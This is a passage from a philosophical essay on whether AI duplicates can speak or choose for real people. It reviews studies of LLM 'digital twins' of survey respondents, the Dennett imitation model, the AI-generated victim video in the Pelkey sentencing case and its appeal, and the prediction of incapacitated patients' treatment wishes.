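Experiments may soon measure that feeling more directly. In *Is it Me?*, Zhang, Villa and El Ali (2026) describe a virtual-reality prototype called ProxyMe. A user answers a question aloud, a language model rewrites the answer, and the user's avatar speaks the new version in a clone of the user's voice. The process takes about 11.6 seconds, which may spoil the illusion. In the planned study, participants will hear their avatar repeat what they said, improve on it or argue for the opposite conclusion, in either a cloned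 or a robotic voice. They will then rate how much they felt in control and how much the words were theirs. These ratings could show when people adopt a machine's words as their own. Zhang and colleagues expect some users to say "It wasn't me!", but the ratings wouldn't settle whether people are entitled to disown words they dislike.

If the program were literally part of Ruth, as an extended self would be, she would have very little room to claim that it had exceeded her instructions. People don't authorise their own hands or give them instructions that they could exceed. There would be no principal and no proxy, and a lie the program told about the treasurer would be her lie. A perfect copy, however, would be someone else with wishes of its own, so Ruth would have to ask whether it minded going to the meeting.

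## Simulations of 1,052 real people: how closely a model reproduces someone's answers

A language model can read a long interview with Ruth and guess how she would answer other questions. Researchers can then ask her the same questions and count how many answers match. The count measures how closely the model reproduces her answers, but it doesn't show whether the model has any of the preferences it predicts.

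Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant talked for about two hours with an automated interviewer, which they knew was a machine. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, a sociological interview study, starting with the person's life story and moving on to subjects such as race and arrest. A language model wrote follow-up questions. For example, if a participant mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask which trails they remembered.

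Participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

A single model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version, simulates every participant, although early versions of the work spoke of one "agent" per person. To simulate a participant, the researchers put her transcript into the prompt, tell the model to answer as she would, and give it up to four questions at a time. Unlike Hubert, the duplicate of Dennett's brain, this method doesn't reproduce the structure of the person's brain.

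The researchers simulated each person in five ways, giving the model her basic demographics, a short self-description, her answers to other survey questions, her interview, or the interview and survey answers together. They always withheld the answer the model had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled parts of the interview script, which left 150 questions.

### Dividing by the person's own consistency

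People don't give the same answers every time. After two weeks, participants repeated only 79.5% of their survey answers, so it would be harsh to mark a model against 100%. Park and colleagues' earlier versions therefore reported a *normalised accuracy*:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the model matches ÷ share of those answers that she repeats two weeks later

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, as the work was first titled, reported 85% for simulations based on interviews. A revision reported 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys and 86% for both together. Those figures came from an older model, GPT-4o. The current version leads with the raw match rates instead. When given both the interview and the survey answers, the model matched 72.8% of participants' answers, and 72.8 ÷ 79.5 is about 92%.

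The table applies the same division to the other conditions. The ratio doesn't show how much a condition improves on giving the sample's most common answer to every question, which scores 59.3%. The last column therefore shows how far each condition gets from 59.3% towards the 79.5% that people score against themselves.

| What the prediction uses | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Distance covered from 59.3% to 79.5% |
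|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

A method that uses no information about any participant scores 75%, so most of the model's score of "92% as accurate as the person herself" could be reached without reading anything about her. Covering two thirds of the remaining distance is still a real achievement. A smaller open model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions got further. It matched 75.2% of answers, a raw rate that isn't scaled to the person's own accuracy as the 75% and 92% are.

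The ratio also hides which questions the model gets wrong. Suppose Ruth answers a hundred questions and, when asked again, changes her answers to twenty that she has never thought much about. A model that matched eighty of her original answers would score 100%, even if the twenty it missed were ones on which she would never change her mind, such as whether she believes in God.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of saying yes each time she is asked a particular question. The chance that two of her answers agree is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always says yes will match her 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80/68, or 118%. It exceeds 100% only because the model always gives her more common answer, while her own answers vary. For the same reason, the ratio inflates a model's score most when the people it simulates are inconsistent.

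### Eighty per cent without knowing anyone

Suppose 80 of the 100 residents in Ruth's building would say yes to repairing the lift. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right 80% of the time, but wrong about all 20 people who disagree. Its accuracy would be the same if the answers were shuffled among the residents.

Another model might correctly identify fifteen of the twenty residents who would say no, but wrongly predict that fifteen of the others would too. It gets 65 of the yeses and 15 of the noes right, so its accuracy is also 80%, even though it is much better at telling residents apart. A correlation across residents shows this difference because it measures whether the people predicted to say yes are the ones who do. The correlation is about 0.49 for this model. Researchers count it as zero for the model that always says yes, because its predictions don't vary.

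The same thing happens on numerical scales. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model given more information might predict 3 and 5. Each model is off by one point per person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. A model can therefore have a low average error just by predicting near the typical answer. A high correlation doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the model that predicts 3 and 5 is still wrong about both people.

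Park and colleagues tested for this directly by having the model answer with no information about anyone. Simulations given only a person's demographics matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the person's real answers only 61% of the time. Simulations given the person's interview and survey answers matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the real ones 73% of the time. These simulations did capture something individual, but they matched the person's answers only 3.6 percentage points more often than they matched a prediction from the person's demographics.

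Some of that accuracy came from information in the interviews, which contained the answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. One participant, for example, mentions that she is enrolled in school, and the model infers that she probably has no supervisor at work. The way people talked mattered surprisingly little. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they instead deleted a random 80% of each transcript, it fell to 67.1%. A program could evidently predict many of Ruth's answers without sounding like her.

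Simulated and real personality trait scores correlated at 0.73 when the model had only demographics and 0.86 when it had the interview and survey answers, against 0.95 for people's own retest. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated these correlations within each participant, across questions, rather than across participants on each question. A within-person correlation can be high because most people have roughly the same profile, for instance if they nearly all call themselves more agreeable than anxious. The average error is more informative here. With demographics alone it was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving everybody the sample average. With the interview and survey answers it fell to 0.47, about halfway to the 0.30 for people's own retest.

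Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the work afterwards.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Ruth's program would have to answer a question that nobody had asked her before. The task in Park's simulations was easier in this respect, because the model often predicted social attitudes from other social attitudes in the same survey.

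Peng and colleagues tested "digital twins", the usual name in this literature for digital duplicates of survey respondents, on new questions. About 2,000 Americans had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and much else. The researchers invited them back for 19 new studies, whose measures they registered in advance, and 1,784 people took part altogether. The studies covered 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and answered the new studies in that person's place.

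Peng and colleagues scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's, so answering 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale earns 0.833. Twins given hundreds of a person's answers averaged 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. The model with no information about the person averaged 0.734, which is 0.014 below the twins with hundreds of answers. Random answers scored 0.629.

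The correlations across people were more encouraging but still low, averaging 0.197 for the full twins, 0.145 with only demographics and 0.080 with no information. The personal data helped a lot on a few outcomes. For people's sense of lacking control, for example, the correlation rose from 0.105 with only demographics to 0.555 with the full data, while accuracy hardly changed. The twins did relatively well on personality and social behaviour, and worse on politics and on questions where one answer is more respectable than the others.

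On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.132 away from those of the demographic twins, 0.175 from those of the model with no information, and 0.252 from those of the actual people. Most of the apparent resemblance to a person was therefore a demographic stereotype added to the model's own defaults. Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best average correlation in any configuration was 0.232.

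*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) found a much stronger individual signal using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households for decades. For each of 500 people, the study gave three open models up to 766 of the person's answers and had them predict 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8%, but this measure gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't comparable with Park's match rates. The best correlation across people was 0.590, three times what Peng and colleagues found.

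Kinzinger and Hartmann also ran one of their models with the personal information removed. It still scored 65–66%, because many of the questions have an answer that most people give. Adding all the known information about the person raised this by 10.8 points. Giving the model more than basic demographics raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the third of questions where the model without personal information had done worst, but by only 2.2 points on the third where it had done best. This is good evidence that the model was using information about individuals, because relying on the usual answers could not have produced the largest gains on the questions where those answers are most often wrong.

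Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German panel carries more information about individuals per question than the American data. The kind of question probably matters as well. They held back 183 questions at random from one large questionnaire about work, housing, income, migration and family, and only seven of them (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values or personality. Someone's other answers reveal a lot about whether she rents or owns, because the facts of a person's life are related. A model that is good at this might correctly predict that Ruth owns her flat and has modest savings, but not what she wants done about the roof.

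Park's study lies somewhere between these two. Peng and colleagues had complained that, without public data, nobody could tell how much the interviews overlapped with the questions. Park's team has partly addressed this by describing in the paper's current version how it removed duplicates and by opening the survey responses to academic researchers, though the interviews remain private. Additional information can also make a model's answers less accurate, as Verasight, a survey firm with an obvious interest in the result, found when it gave GPT-5 people's voting records for its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*.

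### Typical answers for unusual people

If a model falls back on what most people say, it should do worst with people who are unlike most people. For *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three small open models the posts of 125 Facebook users and had each model fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user would. They checked the prediction by reporting errors separately for people with low, medium and high scores.

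GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on a five-point scale for Openness, the trait that covers curiosity and imagination. That was better than drawing scores at random from a large population, which gives an error of 0.68, but two of the small models were off by only 0.47 without seeing any posts. GPT-4's error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. These users had a median score of 4.25 out of 5, so a habit of describing everyone as open-minded would produce this pattern.

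Di Cursi and colleagues then gave the models each person's real trait scores instead of their posts. Most of the models still couldn't turn the scores into matching answers across the whole range, and GPT-4 did so convincingly only for extraversion and neuroticism. So inferring personality from someone's writing was not the only difficulty. These are old models, and the researchers accept that newer ones may do better.

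*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports the same pull towards the middle in newer models. The twins tended to guess too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. On 17 tasks from the same data that Peng and colleagues used to build their twins, six models reached accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations across people on a single item were mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across items within a person were much higher, so the models were much better at predicting which questions get high answers than which people give them.

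Zhang and Ma found a clearer individual signal when they gave the models relevant information. For predicting personality, a selection of related answers worked nearly as well as everything known about the person, and both worked better than demographics. But the scores didn't mean quite the same thing for twins as for people. Before comparing two groups on a trait, psychologists check that each question carries the same weight in measuring it for both groups. None of the comparisons between twins and humans fully passed this check. More than half of the questions carried significantly different weights, so Ruth and her twin could both score 4 for openness with rather different answers.

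The models also showed less human bias than people do. People who hear an arbitrary number before estimating how many countries are in Africa usually shift their estimate towards it. Three of Zhang and Ma's models gave the correct number, 54, in more than 92% of cases. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but for the five models with reported figures, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused it. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 biases found in the human sample.

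Even if the first builder's quote would have swayed Ruth, her twin might well ignore it. She could be glad of that, as Pitkin's Jones would be glad of a level-headed representative. But then the program isn't predicting her choice, and its makers can't claim credit for fidelity.

Errors of this kind matter more when many people send proxies. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes, so a meeting of twins would look more united than the residents are. The twins also shared biases, accepting hiring by algorithm more readily than their humans did and finding targeted advertising less intrusive. Many random mistakes would cancel out in a large vote, but shared biases would not, which is a problem for any scheme like Lavi's that gives every citizen an AI delegate.

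Not all simulations show these distortions. Two of Kinzinger and Hartmann's three models produced about as much variety as real people. In Park's study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups shrank from 7.9 points when the model was given demographics to 5.2 when it was given interviews and survey answers. That 5.2-point gap is as large as the gap in people's own consistency.

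### From answers to choices

So far the models have mostly predicted what people say about themselves from other things they've said about themselves. Park's economic games came closer to testing how people act. In one, a participant had $5 to divide with a stranger who couldn't object. In others, participants decided how much money to entrust to someone, how much to return, how much to pay into a common pot, and whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit him.

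Giving the simulations more information about the person didn't make them more accurate. With all choices on a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. The simulations had errors of 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. They tended more than people did toward the choices that would earn the most money, and the additional information didn't correct this.

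Random choice can't explain this. People's own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90, with an error of 0.21, so there was something stable to predict that two hours of conversation hadn't revealed. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act on this when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of what people do, such as their everyday use of a computer. Five games with small stakes are a narrow sample of human choices, though, and a program might do better at predicting what Ruth buys or how she votes.

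The five psychology experiments provide less evidence about individuals, because each participant saw only one version of each experiment. The results compare groups, so they can't show whether the model could predict how a particular person would have reacted to the other version. The simulations put the five effects in roughly the right order of size, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large with the fullest information and 8.2 times too large with demographics alone.

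A high score on a survey is thus evidence that a model can predict what people say they prefer. A model that has learned from Ruth's survey answers might perfectly predict what she says about the roof but be bad at predicting how she would vote in front of her oldest friend, and no one could tell this from its score on the General Social Survey.

Desires that nobody has asked about are harder still. The researchers in these studies also put every question to the person, because they needed her answer to compare with the model's. For a question she has never faced, the best estimate a score can provide is the model's success rate on similar questions, and the contrast between the German panel and Peng's new studies suggests that this rate may drop sharply when the questions are not similar. Sometimes there may be no answer yet to predict. Some of the survey answers that changed within two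 weeks were probably slips or real changes of mind, but others may have come from people who had no view until they had to give one.

The same problem is worse for reflective preferences. To check a model's prediction of what Ruth would want after informed thought, someone would have to give her the surveyor's report and an afternoon to consider it, and then she could cast the vote herself. Nobody can run that check when the person is unconscious and the model is predicting which treatment she would want.

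## Daniel Dennett and Christopher Pelkey: machines that spoke in a real person's voice

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes how Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser built an imitation of Daniel Dennett. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, by continuing its training on Dennett's writings until it wrote in something like his manner. The computer duplicate in his story "Where Am I?" reproduces everything his brain does, but the researchers had only his writings to work with. Dennett was alive and willing to take part, so they could put the same questions to him and to the model.

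Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the researchers collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. Judges read each question with all five answers and tried to choose Dennett's, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 425 people took part. The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, though the researchers had predicted 80%. About 300 readers of philosophy blogs did roughly as well as the experts, while people with no background in philosophy scored close to chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

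The experts picked Dennett's answer about 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. If they either recognised his answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39% of the time, because 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.20 is about 0.51. The other 49% of their choices were spread over four machine answers, so on average they picked any one of these only about 12% of the time. The experts were wrong as often as they were partly because each question had four machine answers.

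Park and colleagues measured how well a model's answers matched what each person had really said, whereas the judges in this test compared five answers with their own idea of Dennett. An answer could win votes by using his jokes and favourite comparisons even if it defended a view of consciousness that he had attacked for decades. If Dennett had changed his mind about free will just before the test, the judges might have mistaken his sincere answer for one of the machine's. The result for people outside philosophy is the weakest evidence of resemblance, because somebody who has never read Dennett can't notice what an imitation leaves out.

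These scores come from GPT-3, a 2020 model, and a current model with the same material would very probably mislead experts more often. People have since put this kind of imitation to practical use. The philosopher Peter Singer has a public chatbot, Peter Singer AI, that discusses ethics based on his writings. In May 2025 the payments company Klarna presented its quarterly results through an AI avatar of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. The same month, an avatar of Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, gave the opening remarks on an earnings call.

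Dennett was much more worried about where this technology was going, and in a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic* he called for laws against making or passing on "counterfeit people", his term for AI systems that pass for human beings. The imitation of Dennett was not a counterfeit in this sense, because the judges knew that most of the answers they saw came from a machine.

Suppose a campaign group had written to the Dennett model for support and received the reply, "Yes, please add my name to your letter." Even if Dennett would have written the same thing, the group would have had no right to add his name. He had agreed to the training and the test, but that did not authorize the model to speak for him.

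### A sister's script

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, who was 37 and unarmed, at a stoplight in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter, and in May 2025 he came before Judge Todd Lang for sentencing. American courts let victims, or their families after a killing, describe the harm a crime did before the judge decides on a sentence. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, nine relatives and friends had already spoken when Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which a likeness of her brother addressed the court. It was probably the first time anyone had done this in the United States.

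Wales had been stuck on her own statement. "I couldn't help hear his voice in my head of what he would say," she says in NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). So she wrote a script for him. Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that the words were hers and AI supplied only the likeness, which the family made from photographs, videos and recordings of Pelkey's voice. The Dennett model, by contrast, had composed its own answers but had no face or voice.

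The likeness introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI", according to NPR. It told Horcasitas that the two of them could probably have been friends in another life. Speaking as Pelkey, it said, "I believe in forgiveness, and a God who forgives," and added that he always had and still did.

Lang told Pelkey's family that even though they had asked for the maximum sentence, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it", according to News-Press NOW. The words "as you saw it" present the speech as the family's view of Pelkey. Lang was less careful in other remarks. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes him as saying "I loved that AI", calling the video genuine, and finding in it Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas". He also said of Pelkey, who had made no request himself, "I didn't hear him asking for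 the maximum sentence."

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years. The prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven. Some reports call Lang's sentence the maximum, and others call it the presumptive, or standard, term for the offence. According to Bot Mutiny, it was both, because the state had alleged no aggravating factors that would have allowed a longer term.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that the court accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable, because it presented what his sister imagined he would say as if it came directly from him. According to a phrase quoted in Bot Mutiny, the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family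 believed he would have said and his own voice.

The court established that the video had affected the sentence, but couldn't establish how much. Wales told Gault that the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though the court's excerpt of his remarks refers to it several times. Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, called the video "inauthentic" in an interview with FOX 10, but the defence hadn't objected at the hearing, so the court could intervene only for a fundamental error. Its ruling may not be final, since KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors are appealing to the state's Supreme Court.

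### What a spokesperson needs

Kirk Ludwig uses a spokesperson as his main example of proxy agency. When a company's press officer announces a recall, the company has announced it, although most of its staff were doing something else at the time. Ludwig explains this with the idea of a *status function*, a role that people or things have only because people accept that they have it. You can buy lunch with a banknote because people treat it as money. Similarly, the press officer's words count as the company's because its members have given her that role and her listeners recognise it. Shared rules determine what counts as an announcement, much as the rules of chess determine what counts as checkmate. For Ludwig, the members are also agents of the announcement because they set up and maintain the arrangement that makes her words count.

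Like Hobbes's actor, the press officer doesn't need to resemble anyone, but she must be acting in her role to speak for the company. If she tells a friend over dinner that the product is ugly, the company hasn't said so.

To assert something is to put it forward as true and to be answerable if it is false. The press officer can assert for the company that a valve meets the safety standard without understanding valves, and even without believing the claim, since a lie is also an assertion. Asserting something for a person differs from reporting their opinion. If a neighbour tells the residents' meeting that Ruth thinks the roof needs only a patch, he has made a claim about Ruth and is responsible if it is wrong. But if Ruth has appointed him to speak for her and he says on her behalf that the roof needs only a patch, she has made a claim about the roof and may have to correct it.

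A person can also make a promise through somebody else, because a promise can be binding without a sincere intention behind it. Someone who promises to repay a loan while secretly planning to leave the country still owes the money. A spokesperson or a program that delivers such a promise therefore doesn't need to intend anything about the loan. But the principal must have permitted the promise, because it uses up her money or time, and somebody has to be there to keep it.

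By these standards, the Dennett model had no role. If Dennett had appointed it to answer students' questions about his views, and the students had known this, its answers could have been his assertions, even when it got his views wrong. He could have reduced that risk by reading each answer before it went out. He died in April 2024, so he can no longer approve anything new. His heirs might license a Dennett chatbot, but its opinion of a theory published this year would only be a guess at what he would have thought.

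Singer's chatbot has his name and his cooperation, but whether its answers count as his assertions depends on what he has authorised it to do and what its users understand. If they take it as a guide to his books, a bad answer is poor commentary. He would have to stand by its answers or retract them if he had told users to treat them as his own.

An executive's avatar is a simpler case if it only reads a script that the executive has approved. It then delivers the company's statement, as a recording would. A double that invented answers to employees' questions would need a far wider mandate. Employees might plan their lives around a promise such as "Nobody in this office will lose their job," and a company could also face legal liability for its chatbot's statements.

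The video is harder to classify because Wales did have a role. The law allowed her to address the court about her brother's death, but he had never appointed her to make statements for him, so she was entitled to speak only for herself. In her script, however, "I" referred to her brother.

On appeal, the state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work, as Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports. Horcasitas's appeal lawyer, Kristen Reller, objected that the video never disclosed who wrote the words. The likeness's opening line explains where the picture and voice came from but doesn't mention an author. According to Bot Mutiny, the likeness later calls the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was.

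The court added that no disclaimer could have corrected the error. This seems too strong as a general rule, because an opening such as "My sister wrote what you are about to hear" would at least have attributed the words correctly. The court may still be right about the effect on listeners. Lang knew he was watching an AI video but still spoke of Pelkey's forgiveness as a fact. One judge's remarks are weak evidence about judges in general, but they show that someone can know how a likeness was made and still credit its words to the person.

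ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* reports that at the same hearing, Pelkey's brother read out something Pelkey had written himself. This was the reverse of the AI statement, which put Wales's words in Pelkey's voice. The brother didn't need to sound like Pelkey for the words to be Pelkey's. Wales has told Gault that "Chris's sentiment does not change" and that she is ready to read her script aloud in person at the new hearing.

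| What the audience receives | Who chose the words | Whose voice or style | Whose statement it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dennett model's answers | The model | Dennett's | Nobody's |
| An avatar reading a script the executive has approved | The executive or her staff | The executive's | The company's |
| Pelkey's written statement, read by his brother | Pelkey | His brother's | Pelkey's |
| The video | Wales | Pelkey's | Wales's |
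| The same script, read by Wales | Wales | Wales's | Wales's |

### Speaking for the dead

Someone can presumably represent Pelkey even though he is dead. Executors pay dead people's debts and carry out their wills, and few people object that the dead can't supervise them. *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* (2025), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, defended the video along these lines a week after the hearing. It notes that in a homicide case the family already acts in the victim's place.

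The post argues that a killer shouldn't benefit from his victim's silence. If Horcasitas had only wounded Pelkey, Pelkey could have told the judge about it himself. Horcasitas made that impossible by killing him, so the post concludes that any doubts about a substitute should count against the killer. It adds that victim impact statements inform the judge, comfort the bereaved, and make the offender face the harm he caused, and it argues that the likeness could serve all three purposes.

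Courts had also accepted technical aids before. California's Supreme Court allowed an eight-minute home movie of a murder victim's trip to Disneyland with his family. But a federal court excluded a 27-minute film of more than 200 photographs set to music by the Beatles and James Taylor because it was likely to stir up too much sympathy. According to the post, the Pelkey video was the next step in this tradition.

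Wales also knew a great deal about Pelkey, who was her younger brother. The state argued on appeal that the script fitted both what she believed he would have said and the statement he had written himself. The script's message went against what the family wanted from the judge, which is some evidence that she wasn't just expressing her own wishes. That evidence isn't conclusive, because she told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge, and a forgiving victim may make a killing seem worse.

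All this is a good reason to let Wales speak for as long and with as much feeling as she likes, but not to attribute her sentences to her brother. A home movie of Disneyland may be moving, but it shows a trip the family took. The appeals court similarly compared the Pelkey video with photographs shown at sentencing in an earlier murder case, of a dead policeman's children at his graveside. Those photographs came close to being unfair, but they recorded something that had happened, and the Pelkey video didn't.

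The argument about the killer's own wrongdoing has the same limit. If a man burns a contract so that nobody can use it against him, a court has good reason to let witnesses describe what it said, but no reason to let them print another one and sign it for the missing party.

Lang's remarks also show how a likeness can make one source look like two. He said that Pelkey's forgiveness reflected the character he had heard about that day. He had heard about it from Pelkey's family and friends, and a family member wrote the video, so the two accounts were likely to agree. If Wales had read the script in her own voice, it would have been easier to notice that both accounts came from the same people.

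### Forgiving for someone else

Even if Pelkey had appointed his sister to speak for him, it isn't clear that she could have forgiven anyone on his behalf. A lie is still an assertion, and an insincere promise is still binding, so a spokesperson can assert and promise things without sharing anybody's feelings. Forgiveness seems different, at least on a view that philosophers often trace to Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, that forgiving someone means giving up your resentment of them. On this view, a victim who says "I forgive you" but resents the offender as much as before hasn't forgiven him.

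Nobody can give up another person's resentment, just as a friend can't get over Ruth's grief for her. If forgiving means giving up resentment, a spokesperson can report that the victim has forgiven someone, but can't forgive on the victim's behalf. Wales had no forgiveness to report in her video, because her brother had never told her that he forgave Horcasitas. She had to imagine what he would have felt.

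People also disagree about who is entitled to forgive. In *The Sunflower*, the Holocaust survivor Simon Wiesenthal recalls being taken from a work detail to the bedside of a dying SS man. The man had helped to murder Jewish families and wanted a Jew to forgive him. Wiesenthal left without answering, and later asked other people what he should have done. The theologian Abraham Joshua Heschel replied that nobody can forgive crimes committed against someone else. On this view, no living person can fully forgive a murder, which some people find too harsh.

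Wales was much closer to Pelkey than Wiesenthal was to those families. Horcasitas took her brother from her, and she could forgive him for that. But the likeness addressed him as "the man who shot me", and if Heschel is right, only Pelkey could forgive the shooting.

Other philosophers compare forgiveness to cancelling a debt. The victim has a claim against the wrongdoer, perhaps a right to go on blaming him or to demand an apology, and forgives by giving it up. This makes delegation at least possible, since a lender can tell a clerk to write off a loan. But the clerk would still need the lender's instruction, and Pelkey had left none. Heirs can cancel debts owed to the dead without an instruction, but only because they inherit the claim. It would take a further argument to show that a man's right to blame his killer passes to his sister along with his property.

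A victim can come closer to forgiving a killer in advance. Christian de Chergé, the prior of a Trappist monastery in Algeria during the civil war of the 1990s, wrote a testament in case he was murdered. His family opened it after he was kidnapped and died in 1996. In it he hoped for a moment of clarity before death in which he could forgive, with all his heart, whoever killed him. His family could have read this to his killers with much more justification than Wales had, because both the words and the wish were de Chergé's. Yet even he wrote about forgiving as something he would still have to do when the time came.

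In the lines that CBS News quotes, Pelkey's likeness doesn't say "I forgive you" either. The script has him say that he believes in forgiveness, and Lang inferred that he forgave the man who shot him. What Wales knew about her brother supports a more modest claim, that he believed in forgiveness and would probably have forgiven the man. She can tell a judge this in her own name. The defence can dispute it, and the judge can weigh it as the opinion of someone who loved him.

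## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

Suppose Ruth has a stroke that leaves her in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine. Her doctors ask her son whether they should try to restart her heart if it stops. Unlike Pelkey's sister, he has legal authority to act for someone else, but he still has to work out what Ruth would want.

Many families face this problem. I.M. Matters' *Nearly one-third of older adults need end-of-life decisions made but lack ability* (2010) describes a study of 3,746 Americans who died between 2000 and 2006 aged 60 or over. About 30% needed decisions about their treatment near the end of life but could no longer make them. The share is far higher in intensive care, where, according to *I Wish I Knew*, most deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment and very few of the patients can take part in that decision.

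Ruth could have written an advance directive, a document saying which treatments she would accept if she became unable to decide. Most people never write one, and those who do can't foresee every illness. Without clear instructions, doctors in most American states turn to a *surrogate*, either someone the patient chose or the next relative on a list in state law. The surrogate is supposed to apply *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains that the main alternative is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

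Medical knowledge alone is often not enough to decide whether to resuscitate a patient. Resuscitation might give Ruth several more good years or keep her alive in a state she would have hated, and people disagree about whether that risk is worth taking.

### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that had put 151 imaginary situations to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one situation, the patient imagined that a stroke had left her in a coma from which she would probably never wake, and said whether doctors should revive her if her heart stopped. The surrogate separately predicted her answer. Across all the situations, surrogates were right in 68% of 19,526 comparisons.

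Surrogates the patients had chosen were no better at predicting what patients wanted than relatives the law would have picked. Surrogates who had talked with the patient about treatment beforehand did no better than those who hadn't. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

Relatives may err partly because they consult their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in couples to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. Their predictions were similar to their own decisions. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside.

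The 68% is how often relatives' predictions matched what a competent person said about an imaginary illness. The studies used imaginary illnesses because nobody can ask a patient in a coma. Relatives may do worse in real decisions, when they are frightened and have to absorb difficult medical facts. The average also depends heavily on the questions, as the same researchers found when they compared relatives with a very simple rule.

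### From a rule of thumb to a digital twin

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) proposes using a computer to predict a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. There was too little data to distinguish between different kinds of people, so the first version made the same prediction for everyone in the same condition. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. This rule drew on opinion surveys, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

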